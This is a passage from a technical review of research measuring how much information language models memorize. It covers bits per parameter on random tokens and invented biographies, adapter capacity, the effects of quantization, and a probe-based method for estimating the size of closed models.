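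They illustrate the difference with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. They trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models soon predicted perfectly. Under another, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random noise. Under a third, their loss kept falling slowly as they learned more of the patterns. Only the data from the third rule had high epiplexity, although all three rules are equally short.

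In natural data, they found the most structure in web text, less in chess games and the least in small images, where over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. Structure was a small fraction of the total in every case. Hoffmann's scaling law gives a similar result for a trillion tokens of text. Even with a very large model, about 2.7 bits per token remain unpredictable, 27 times the estimated structure.

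For privacy, the unpredictable part can matter more. Finzi and colleagues give a file of randomly generated API keys, which work as passwords for software, as an example of data with almost no learnable structure. A model that memorized one of those keys would have stored something harmful, but its epiplexity estimate would hardly change.

### Guarantees from short descriptions

A short description also limits how far a model's success on its training data can be due to memorization. At most 2^C models have descriptions of C bits, so if the training set is large compared with C, it is unlikely that any of them fits the data well by luck. In a simple form, for m independent examples and a description method chosen in advance, the following holds with probability at least 1−δ:

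error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

With ten million examples and a description of one million bits, the two error rates differ by at most about 19 percentage points. The limit rises to 59 points if the description is ten million bits long, which is of little use. A model with hundreds of millions of parameters therefore needs drastic compression for the guarantee to be useful.

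Sanae Lotfi and colleagues achieved this for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by training models so that only a small number of adjustable values had to be described. Their guarantees covered models of over 800 million parameters and improved with model size. They concluded that this disproved the claim that larger language models are simply better at regurgitating their training data. But *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. It counts tokens instead of documents as the examples, which makes m far larger, and obtains guarantees for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

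These results are good evidence that language models do more than repeat their training text, but weak evidence about whether a model stores any one work, because a description of a few million bits can contain all of *The Great Gatsby*.

### How far a model is a lossy copy

A lossy compressor, such as the JPEG format for photographs, saves space by discarding detail, so it can restore only an approximate copy. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that training a language model is also lossy compression, because the model keeps only the information that serves its training objective. They report that training brings models close to a theoretical limit on how efficiently they can compress. Courts have also compared weights with JPEG and MP3 files.

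The comparison to lossy compression is right about the amounts, since the weights are far too small to hold the training text and training discards most of the text's unpredictable detail. It also fits the way a model can give the gist of an article in different words. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that this copying is looser than image compression. A compressed photograph departs from a definite original, while a text can be reworded and keep most of its meaning and usefulness.

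The comparison with JPEG is misleading because it suggests that a model loses information evenly. A JPEG normally has one quality setting for the whole picture. Training has no such setting, and how much a model retains varies enormously from one text to another, as Cooper and colleagues found with books. A model also doesn't necessarily lose fine detail first. It may retain a much-repeated licence notice word for word and nothing of an article that appeared once in its training data.

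A JPEG file also stores only one photograph, so deleting it leaves the others intact, whereas many training examples share the same stored information in a language model. Thousands of web pages give the boiling point of water, but the model needs to store it only once. Removing any one of those pages from the training set would probably change nothing, but removing all of them might remove the fact from the model. The estimate of 0.1 bits per token is therefore only an average, not an amount stored separately for each token.

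Chinchilla could compress speech that it had never encountered, whereas a JPEG of one photograph doesn't help compress another. In this respect, the weights are more like the JPEG software than a JPEG file. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a more extreme case, a question-and-answer method that can sometimes convey a language model's response in fewer than 10 bits. That is too few to contain a paragraph, so the receiving model has to supply nearly all of it.

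A language model stores its general knowledge and its memory of particular texts in the same weights, unlike photo compression, where the software and the files are separate and each can be measured. A compression rate such as Chinchilla's 8.3% on Wikipedia therefore combines the savings from both. Separating the two savings requires either training data with nothing general to learn or a reference model to account for the general knowledge.

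## Experiments that train on random data

Random strings contain no general patterns for a model to learn. Suppose a program generates sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. The tokens are independent, both within a sequence and across sequences, so a model needs at least 704 bits on average to encode a sequence it has not trained on. If a model needs only 100 bits to encode a sequence after training on it, the other 604 must come from information about that sequence in its weights. Experimenters know the exact distribution that generated the data, so they can do this subtraction without a reference model.

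A random dataset of limited size still has accidental patterns. Liu's *Memory 1* gives the example of 100 tosses of a fair coin that happen to produce 52 heads. A model can lower its loss on those tosses by predicting heads, but this won't help with any future toss. The pattern exists only in that dataset, so learning it also counts as memorization.

### The plateau at 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues used random sequences of this kind to measure total capacity. For each training sequence, they subtract its code length under the trained model from 704 and count any negative result as zero. The sum over the training set is the number of bits the model has memorized, and the capacity is the largest sum that the model reaches with any size of dataset:

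capacity = max over dataset sizes of Σ max(0, 704 − code length of the sequence)

They trained networks with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but only 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step, so the models went through the smaller datasets tens of thousands of times.

When trained on few sequences, a model memorized nearly everything, and doubling the number of sequences doubled the bits memorized. Beyond a certain number of sequences, the total stopped growing, and adding more only reduced the average amount memorized per sequence. This maximum was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The 2026 conference version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate. Cover's limit of two bits per weight is lower, but it applies only to single-layer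 networks.

One of the networks had 8 layers, a width of 256 and 6.86 million parameters. At 16-bit precision, it memorized up to 25.1 million bits, or just over 3.65 bits per parameter. This is equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences of 704 bits each. Morris and colleagues also give this network's capacity as "23.9 MB", but the unit must be megabits, because 25.1 million bits are 23.9 megabits if a megabit is 2²⁰ bits. The capacity is only about 3.1 megabytes. The weights take up 13.7 megabytes, so by the counting bound they could not hold 23.9 megabytes.

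When Morris and colleagues trained with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, average capacity rose from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Doubling the size of the weights added only 9% to the amount they memorized, and the share of their bits filled by memorized data fell from 22% to 12%. The last digits of a parameter probably affect the output too little for training to use them. The number of parameters is therefore a better guide to capacity than the size of the file.

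### The same models on real text

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text from FineWeb, after removing duplicates. For this text, they replaced the figure of 704 bits with the code length under a larger language model, which served as the reference model.

On small datasets, memorization grew with the size of the dataset, much as it had for random data. On larger ones, the number of memorized bits fell. The model's predictions for unseen text began to improve at about the point where the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. A rise and then a fall in the error on new data is called double descent, and researchers had already seen it in many kinds of network. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with room for every passage can store them separately, whereas a model without enough room has to save space by storing what the passages have in common.

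A rough calculation shows where this change should come for the network with 6.86 million parameters. If web text were as unpredictable as random tokens, about 36,000 passages of 64 tokens would fill the network. At Shannon's rate of one bit per letter, a passage carries about 250 bits, so filling the network would take about 100,000 passages. Llama 3's training set is far beyond any such point.

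The measurement method may account for part of the fall in memorization. Suppose the larger reference model needs 180 bits to encode a passage, while a small model needs 230 bits before training on the passage and 190 after. The small model's weights then hold about 40 bits that help predict the passage, but the method counts zero because the small model still needs more bits than the reference model. The figures for large datasets could therefore be too low.

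Morris and colleagues also tested extraction by giving a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checking whether it continued with the correct text. When the training set was very small, the models completed every training passage. As the training set grew, the success rate fell to almost the same rate as for passages the model had never seen. That rate was above zero because some passages are predictable enough for a model to complete without having stored them. Morris and colleagues conclude that for large training sets without duplicates, generalization explains all the successful extraction.

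This result is a good reason to test any extraction method on unseen text too, but it doesn't show that large training sets make extraction harmless, since a model can memorize a few passages even when the average success rate is low. Real training sets also contain many copies of popular texts, whereas Morris and colleagues deliberately removed duplicates from their data. Even so, their models memorized some passages much better than others. In a 20-million-parameter model with more training text than it could hold, the most memorized passages tended to be those with the rarest words, as Feldman's argument about rare subtypes would predict. The model could reproduce one string of Japanese words from its first token.

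The same experiments produced a formula that relates capacity and dataset size to the success of membership inference.

### Estimates from half a bit to four bits

Later experiments with random data have given quite different numbers. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used the same kind of sequences and the same measure, but started from models already trained on text. Song and Ye measured how many random labels their small networks could store. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on random strings of 100 binary digits, some of which appeared far more often than others.

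| Source | Training data | Trainable parameters | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Sequences of 64 random tokens | 100,000 to 20 million | Bits saved in encoding | About 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | The same | 2.2 million | Bits saved in encoding | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on that model | The same | 12,000 to 197,000 | Bits saved in encoding | 2.0 to 3.4 |
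| Song and Ye | One random label per example | 5,600 to 20,700 | Bits saved, less a penalty for confident errors | 0.79 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Strings of 100 random bits, unequally common | Up to 57 million | 100 bits per string, at 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |

In each of these studies, storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Even a single layer of weights shows a plateau. When Liu trained one to assign one of 40 random labels to each of up to 400 random inputs, the number of correct answers rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off. If each correct label counts for its full 5.3 bits, the layer stored about half a bit per weight. The level of the plateau is harder to compare between studies because they differ in training time, data and scoring.

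### Training time and the adapter measurements

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that people train on top of a finished model, whose own weights stay frozen. In the most common kind, called LoRA, the extra weights change a matrix W of the model to

W + (a/r)BA

where A and B are narrow matrices, a is a fixed scale and the rank r sets their width. For a matrix of 192 by 192 numbers, a rank-1 adapter has 384 trainable numbers instead of 36,864. People often share adapters as separate files, sometimes after training them on private data such as customer conversations, so it is useful to know how much an adapter can hold.

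Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a model with 2.2 million parameters and trained them on random sequences. They put some adapters on the model's attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and others on its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They took readings after different numbers of training steps, in bits per trainable parameter:

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
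|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, both kinds of layer | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 adapter, both kinds of layer | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

The figure for the whole model is close to the 3.83 bits that Morris and colleagues found at 32-bit precision. This is good support for their estimate, because the training program and the starting point were different. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that the models had not trained on, and found less than a quarter of a bit of apparent memorization in each.

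All the readings were still rising after 256,000 steps, by 2 to 7% for each doubling of training time. In the shortest runs they were 14 to 34% lower than in the longest. Basareh and colleagues likewise argue that earlier estimates of capacity reflect short training and too little tuning. But stopping at 16,000 steps lowered the figure for the whole model only from 3.95 to 3.04, so only a far larger shortfall in training could explain a result below one bit.

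Adapters store less per parameter than whole models partly because they can act only through the frozen network. A model trained on text makes confident but wrong predictions for random tokens. The 2.2-million-parameter model at first needed 1,165 bits for each random sequence, and the adapter had to remove the 461 excess bits before the method counted anything as stored. Pretraining was not necessary for storage. On a frozen network with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's outputs were too small to produce confident predictions. After Tan and colleagues added one trainable number to scale up the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than it did on the pretrained model with the same addition.

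The measurements on larger models are less complete. A rank-1 adapter on a model with half a billion parameters stored 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000. One on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.00 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps. Tan and colleagues calculate that a typical rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model can store about 10 megabytes of incompressible data at 2 bits per parameter. That is enough for the names and phone numbers of several hundred thousand people.

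### Random labels and unequal repetition

Song and Ye's figure of 0.79 bits comes from a different task. Each example was a string of four random tokens with one random label out of 115, so the network had only 6.8 bits to store per example and had to recognize the whole input to retrieve them. Their training settings also made memorization harder. Strong weight decay pulled every parameter towards zero, and dropout switched off a random fifth of the values in the feed-forward layers at each step. Song and Ye used these settings because they needed to measure capacity under the same conditions as in their modular division experiments.

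The scoring may have lowered the figure further. Morris and colleagues count a badly predicted sequence as zero, while Song and Ye subtract bits for it. Under Song and Ye's scoring, giving the correct label a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3 bits off the total, because an uninformed guess would give it 1 in 115.

Song and Ye also measured how long memorization takes. Their fitted curve depends only on f, the size of the dataset in bits as a fraction of the network's measured capacity:

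passes through the data ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f)

A network learns 99% of the labels in about 37 passes when they fill a tenth of its capacity, but it needs about 3,100 when they fill half. The curve covers only datasets of up to about half the measured capacity, but it shows why training time matters so much near the limit. The last labels take by far the most passes to learn, so an experiment that stops early will miss them.

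Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 100,000 strings, with the k-th most common appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/k, roughly as words do in English. Over a full run of their 12-layer models, the most common string appeared about 4 million times and the rarest about 40 times. Most training steps were on strings that the model already knew. The 12-layer models stored about 1 bit per parameter and the one-layer models about 0.5, and the loss was still falling slowly at the end.

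The threshold that Nguyen and colleagues use makes their result harder to compare with other studies. They treat a string as memorized once the model predicts its digits with 90% accuracy, and then count all 100 bits. In principle, a model can reach 90% accuracy with as little as 53 bits about the string, so the count can be too high. It can also be too low, because a string at 80% accuracy adds nothing to the total, although the model must hold at least 28 bits about it. They acknowledge that their estimate may depend on the threshold, the length of the strings, the learning rate and the distribution of the data. Nobody has changed these one at a time to see which matters most, but unequal repetition probably explains much of the difference between the studies.

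All of these figures are lower bounds on what the networks could store, because other settings of the same weights might hold more data than the ones training found. A measurement of 3.6 bits per parameter therefore does not rule out a higher capacity, and for 16-bit numbers the only firm upper limit is still the counting bound of 16 bits per parameter. The networks were also small. The largest in the original measurement had 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than the smallest Llama 3, so the figure of 3.6 gigabytes for that model assumes that the trend continues well beyond the sizes anyone has tested this way.

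### Faster memorization in larger models

Larger models also memorize after fewer exposures. More parameters give a network more room, but that doesn't obviously explain why it would store more from each exposure. In language models, the reason may be that a larger model knows more about language and so has less left to learn about each sentence. But Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect with random strings, where such knowledge doesn't help.

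Song and Ye's curve suggests another explanation, since a given dataset takes up a smaller fraction of a larger model's capacity. This may be part of the answer, but Nguyen and colleagues also found that the same model memorizes faster with practice. When they replaced all the strings with new ones after 40,000 steps, accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The model's size had not changed, and nothing in the old strings helped to predict the new ones. The model had apparently learned how to memorize, an effect they call meta-memorization.

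The same effect appears within a single run. A model learns rarer strings later in training, after more practice. In the 12-layer models, a string ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many exposures, up to a rank that increased with model size. After the strings changed, the largest one-layer model memorized some of the new strings from a single exposure.

To find out what the practice had changed, Nguyen and colleagues swapped weights between two stages of training in one-layer models. They saved a model's weights just before switching it to new strings and again at the end of training, when it had forgotten the first set. They then put the old feed-forward weights back into the final model and kept its new attention weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set of strings better than chance. At least some information about particular strings must therefore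 have been in the feed-forward weights.

The attention layer seems to have learned a more general skill. When the model read one of 1,000 new strings, a simple classifier could identify the string from the attention layer's output more than 80% of the time, but from the feed-forward layers' output less than half of the time. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention describes the string so far, and the feed-forward layers use that description to look up the next digit. A good way of describing strings also works for new ones, so the model has to learn it only once.

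Adapters on feed-forward layers also stored more data, about 1.5 times as much per parameter as adapters on attention layers. But the attention adapters still stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store data too, even though training tends to put more of it in feed-forward layers.

It is uncertain whether language models improve at memorizing in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models only to memorize, while a language model has to use the same weights for grammar and general knowledge too. If language models do improve this way, a large one would be more likely to memorize a private detail that appears once late in training than the same detail near the beginning.

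### Random secrets in an ordinary task

Training on random strings fills as much of a network's capacity as possible. To see how much an ordinary task uses, Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, it would have room for more than 4 million bits. They measured how much better it compressed the answers in its training set than other answers, and used adapters trained on neither set to correct for any difference in difficulty. The adapter held only about 190 bits specific to its training examples, or a tenth of a bit per example. It could already add, so storing the answers would have helped it little.

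In another experiment, the task was to find a fact in a short personnel record, and the training set included some secret eight-digit numbers that no record contained. The adapter could answer those questions only from memory. Each number carries 26.4 bits:

| Times in the training set | Exposures over three passes | Bits stored, on average | Typical probability of the correct number |
|---|---|---|---|
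| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

After three exposures, the adapter had stored some information about a typical secret, but extracting the secret would still take millions of attempts. After twelve exposures, a few hundred attempts would probably be enough.

These results are for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains directly on the correct answers. Tan and colleagues also trained the adapter by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. On addition, the adapter reached about the same accuracy and stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples. It stored nothing measurable about the secrets, because the model never guessed an eight-digit number correctly and so never received a reward that could reveal one.

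## Experiments that train on invented facts, and how the estimates compare

Invented facts let experimenters measure how much factual knowledge a model stores almost as exactly as they can measure its storage of random strings. A program picks each fact from a known list, which fixes how many bits the fact contains. A model can only recite a random string, which has one fixed wording, but it may see a fact such as a date of birth in many wordings, and a useful model can then give that fact in answer to a question it didn't see in training.

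### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated short biographies of up to 20 million people who do not exist. Their program drew each person's details independently:

| Detail | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
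| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |

These add up to 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but that follows from the employer, so it adds no bits.

Names carry information too. The program could choose from 160 million possible names, so a model that has learned nothing about the data needs 27.25 bits to encode one. A model that has learned which 100,000 names are in the data still can't predict whose biography comes next, so it needs 16.61 bits. The difference, 10.64 bits per person, is the information the second model has learned about names.

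Allen-Zhu and Li turn this into a capacity ratio, in bits per parameter:

R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − value loss)] / P

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of details and P the number of parameters. The losses are code lengths in bits, summed over the tokens that spell out the name or the details. The sums leave out stock phrases such as "She completed her education". A model with 3 million parameters that had learned everything about 100,000 people would hold 5.8 million bits, or about 1.9 bits per parameter.

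For each exposure, the program wrote a new biography by choosing one of 50 sentences for each detail and shuffling the order of the sentences. This allows about 11 trillion biographies per person, so even 1,000 exposures rarely repeat a text. After 1,000 exposures, the best networks stored 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter, whether they were deep or shallow, at sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters. When storing the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the network learned nearly all of it. After only 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

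At the higher figure of 2 bits per parameter, Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Their estimate covers the facts in those sources but not the wording. The text itself is about 20 billion words long and would take around 100 billion bits at Shannon's rate of one bit per letter.

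Varying the wording of the biographies had less effect on how much a network stored than on whether it could use those facts to answer questions. When every person had a single fixed biography, the capacity ratio was only slightly below 2. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that models trained this way could recite the biographies but answer almost no questions about them. When the wording varied, they fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The models answered nearly as well as they recited, and only those right at their capacity lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2. Two models can therefore store about the same number of bits about a person even if only one can answer questions about that person, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the weights lack the fact.

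Networks without feed-forward layers also reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. After 100 exposures, removing those layers reduced capacity by more than a third. Feed-forward layers therefore seem to increase how quickly a network stores data more than how much it can store, which fits the evidence from adapters that attention layers can hold data too.

### Rare facts among junk

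In real training sets, most facts are surrounded by unrelated text. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li drew one-eighth of the training tokens from biographies of a target group and seven-eighths from biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average. Each person in the target group still had 100 exposures, but the model's capacity for their details fell by as much as a factor of 20, from about 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05.

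The junk slowed down the learning of the useful facts. It did not fill the weights, because the networks learned almost none of it. After 300 exposures to each useful fact, networks trained with junk stored a third of the useful information that networks trained without it stored after 100. After 1,000 exposures, they still stored less by a factor of 1.3. When the other seven-eighths of the tokens repeatedly described only 1,000 people, the networks stored just as much useful information as they did without junk.

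Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting a website's name at the top of each page, because a network can learn which names precede text worth storing. So the number of exposures alone does not determine whether a model will store a fact, and the effect of a hundred mentions could vary greatly between training sets.

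### Rounding the weights

People often quantize a language model before running it, rounding each weight to fewer binary digits to save memory. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their 16-bit weights to 8 bits, the networks still stored 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of what the counting bound allows for 8-bit numbers. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of information, so the rounding itself must have destroyed some. They suggested that good 4-bit models might have to train with rounded weights from the start.

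Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tried that on the same kind of biographies. Their smallest networks, with 2.5 million parameters, reached 89% of normal capacity when trained at 4 bits, but networks with 50 million parameters reached only 32%. For ternary weights, which can take only three values and so hold at most 1.58 bits each, the figures were 36% and 6%. At 25 million parameters, ternary weights cut measured capacity by a factor of 11 but raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by a factor of only 1.6.

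Larger ternary networks at first stored more, about 0.35 to 0.40 bits per parameter, then collapsed late in training as the learning rate fell. But the collapse may exaggerate how much the weights lost. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined the loss on individual tokens in 11 collapsed networks, the entire increase came from the month of birth, which the networks had never learned to predict. The formula for R adds up the losses on all the details, so very confident wrong guesses about the month offset, in the estimate, bits that the networks still held about other details, such as the day and year of birth.

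Released models lose less from rounding than the drop from 2 bits to 0.7 would suggest. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) reports that 4-bit and 8-bit versions of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recalled somewhat fewer facts, but not so many fewer that quantization became impractical. One likely reason is that the networks in the biography experiments were storing as much as they could, and a model that stores less than its capacity can tolerate more rounding error in its weights.

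Many passages that a model has memorized word for word also survive rounding. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) tested the Pythia models, whose training text is public, on 64-token passages from published lists of what each model had memorized. Given the first half of a passage, the model had to produce the second half exactly. At 8 bits, the models kept at least 97% of the passages they had reproduced at full precision. At 4 bits, with the best rounding method, the 160-million-parameter model kept 39%, the 410-million-parameter model 27% and the 1-billion-parameter model 72%. General prediction in the largest model worsened by only about 4%, so memorized text was more fragile than general ability. Sasi expects larger models to retain even more, but the evidence is weak because the results cover only three sizes and retention did not rise steadily with size.

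### Facts from real databases

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used facts about real companies instead of the tidy, equally important details of invented people. The facts came from a commercial database of 10 million companies, with fields such as founding date, legal representative and longitude. They defined a network's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn with 95% accuracy. Capacity grew in proportion to network size, and a line fitted to networks with up to 38 million parameters outside the embedding table correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. Capacity also grew with training, quickly at first, and levelled off at about 1,000 passes through the data. With fewer than about 35 passes, the networks hardly reached 95% accuracy on any set of facts.

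Lu and colleagues found the same proportional growth for facts from Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion entries by their count. They calculate that a model would need a trillion parameters outside the embedding table to memorize all of it in 100 passes, or about 67 parameters per fact. An invented biography has six details that average 8 bits each, so at 1 bit per parameter, each detail takes about 8 parameters. The two results are compatible because many Wikidata values are names or long numbers that contain far more than 8 bits, and a count of correct answers leaves out partly learned facts.

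The same experiments showed that a network can use capacity to store information it already has. Lu and colleagues trained networks to give a company's registration number from its name and its name from the number. The second direction took as much capacity as the same number of facts about other companies. Differences between two companies' longitudes also took as much capacity as unrelated facts, although they can be calculated from the longitudes. Only closely matched details, such as a company's type and the code for that type, shared storage. Counting the distinct information in a training set can therefore underestimate the capacity a network will use to store it.

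Tuning may explain part of this waste. Basareh and colleagues also trained networks on symmetric facts (if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A). The symmetry saved no space when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, but when they also tuned weight decay and how the learning rate falls during training, networks could store symmetric facts with fewer parameters than unrelated ones.

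### Logarithmic width and two bits per parameter

The logarithmic growth in width that Basareh and colleagues found at first seems to contradict the proportional growth in all these experiments. To answer every question about N random facts, a one-layer transformer needed a width d of about

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

They conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width. But the embedding table has a row of d numbers for each entity, so it grows along with the facts:

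| Facts | Width needed | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter, counting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The fourth column rises so much because most of the information is in the table. The last column levels off, staying between 2.04 and 2.19 bits in the six largest datasets.

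It levels off because the bits per entity and the length of an entity's row both grow with the logarithm of the number of entities, so their ratio changes little. Each entity is the subject of three facts, and with n entities each answer carries log₂ n bits. For 16,640 entities, that makes 42 bits per entity. The entity's row has 19 numbers, so that is 2.2 bits per number.

The ratio hardly depends on the embedding table's share of the parameters either. In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the network needed a width of 45 instead of 6. Only 26% of its parameters were in the table, and it stored 1.8 bits per parameter. With 9,216 entities and one relation, nearly all the parameters were in the table, and the network stored 2.2 bits per parameter.

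Adding layers gave a similar result. At a width of 8, a one-layer network could learn 730 facts and a 16-layer network could learn 4,850, less than seven times as many. But the larger set of facts also needed a larger table. Counting all parameters, including those in the table, the two networks stored 2.0 and 1.9 bits per parameter. These networks were trained on each fact up to 40,000 times, forty times as often as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, and still stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

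### Inferring a model's size from what it knows

If size limits how many facts a model can store, then the number of facts it knows should indicate something about its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026) applies this idea to closed models, whose makers publish neither the weights nor the number of parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The most obscure cover facts such as the founding years of little-known museums and the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. In the paper's current version, among models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

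The paper's first version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found that it raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. After they fixed both problems, the estimate fell to 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Li replied that other scoring rules gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion for the same model, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and estimates 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

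The estimates move so much because five extra percentage points double the estimated size. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which on this scale would make it more than 20 times smaller. But in one of the harder levels it declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for its predecessor, and a refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer.

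The conversion also assumes that models of equal size had similar training, which the biography experiments give good reason to doubt. Capacity halved when exposures fell from 1,000 to 100, and junk text could reduce it twentyfold. Li's data show that the effect also varies by type of fact. Models recognized the names of well-known places and institutions 73% of the time but gave the correct founding year 47% of the time, probably because most pages that mention a famous bridge do not say when it opened. Even a small model could store all 1,400 answers, which at about 9 bits each would fit in less than 2 kilobytes. A company could therefore make a small model look much larger by training it on more text of this kind.

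On models of known size, half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the true value. In the worst cases, Li's method estimated 490 billion parameters for a model with 70 billion, and 18 billion for one with 109 billion. Very few open models have more than a trillion parameters, so the largest estimates depend on extending the line past nearly all of the data.

Li also found that, at a given size, open models released up to June 2026 knew hardly more rare facts than those from 2023, although they were much better at reasoning. Sturgeon and Chan tried several ways to overturn this result, as reported in the first version of Li's paper, and could not. Li's result suggests that better training methods have not greatly changed how much factual knowledge a parameter holds in practice.

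The other finding was that the total number of parameters in mixture-of-experts models predicted their scores better than the number that run at once. These models have many alternative feed-forward blocks and run only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li had seen the same in small networks. Their network with 32 experts per layer used under 9% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary network.

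### The estimates side by side

| Experiment | Data | What counts as stored | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Bits saved in encoding | Tens of thousands near capacity | 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random tokens | Bits saved in encoding | 256,000 training steps | 3.95 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Bits saved, less a penalty for confident errors | About 3,100 to fill half the capacity | 0.79 |
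| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings, unequally common | Strings predicted with 90% accuracy | 40 to 4 million | 0.5 to 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Bits saved on names and details | 1,000 | 2 |
| The same, rounded to 4 bits | Invented biographies | Bits saved on names and details | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| The same, fewer exposures | Invented biographies | Bits saved on names and details | 100 | 1 |
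| The same, with seven-eighths junk | Invented biographies | Bits saved on names and details | 100 | About 0.05 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar, ternary weights | Invented biographies | Bits saved on names and details | Up to 1,000 | 0.35 to 0.40 at the peak |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Smallest network with every answer right | Up to 40,000 | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Lu and colleagues | Wikidata facts | Facts recalled with 95% accuracy | 100 | One fact per 67 parameters |

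Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the figure of 2 bits from losses at 16-bit precision and used quantization only to see what would survive it. Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe the figure as an estimate made through quantization.

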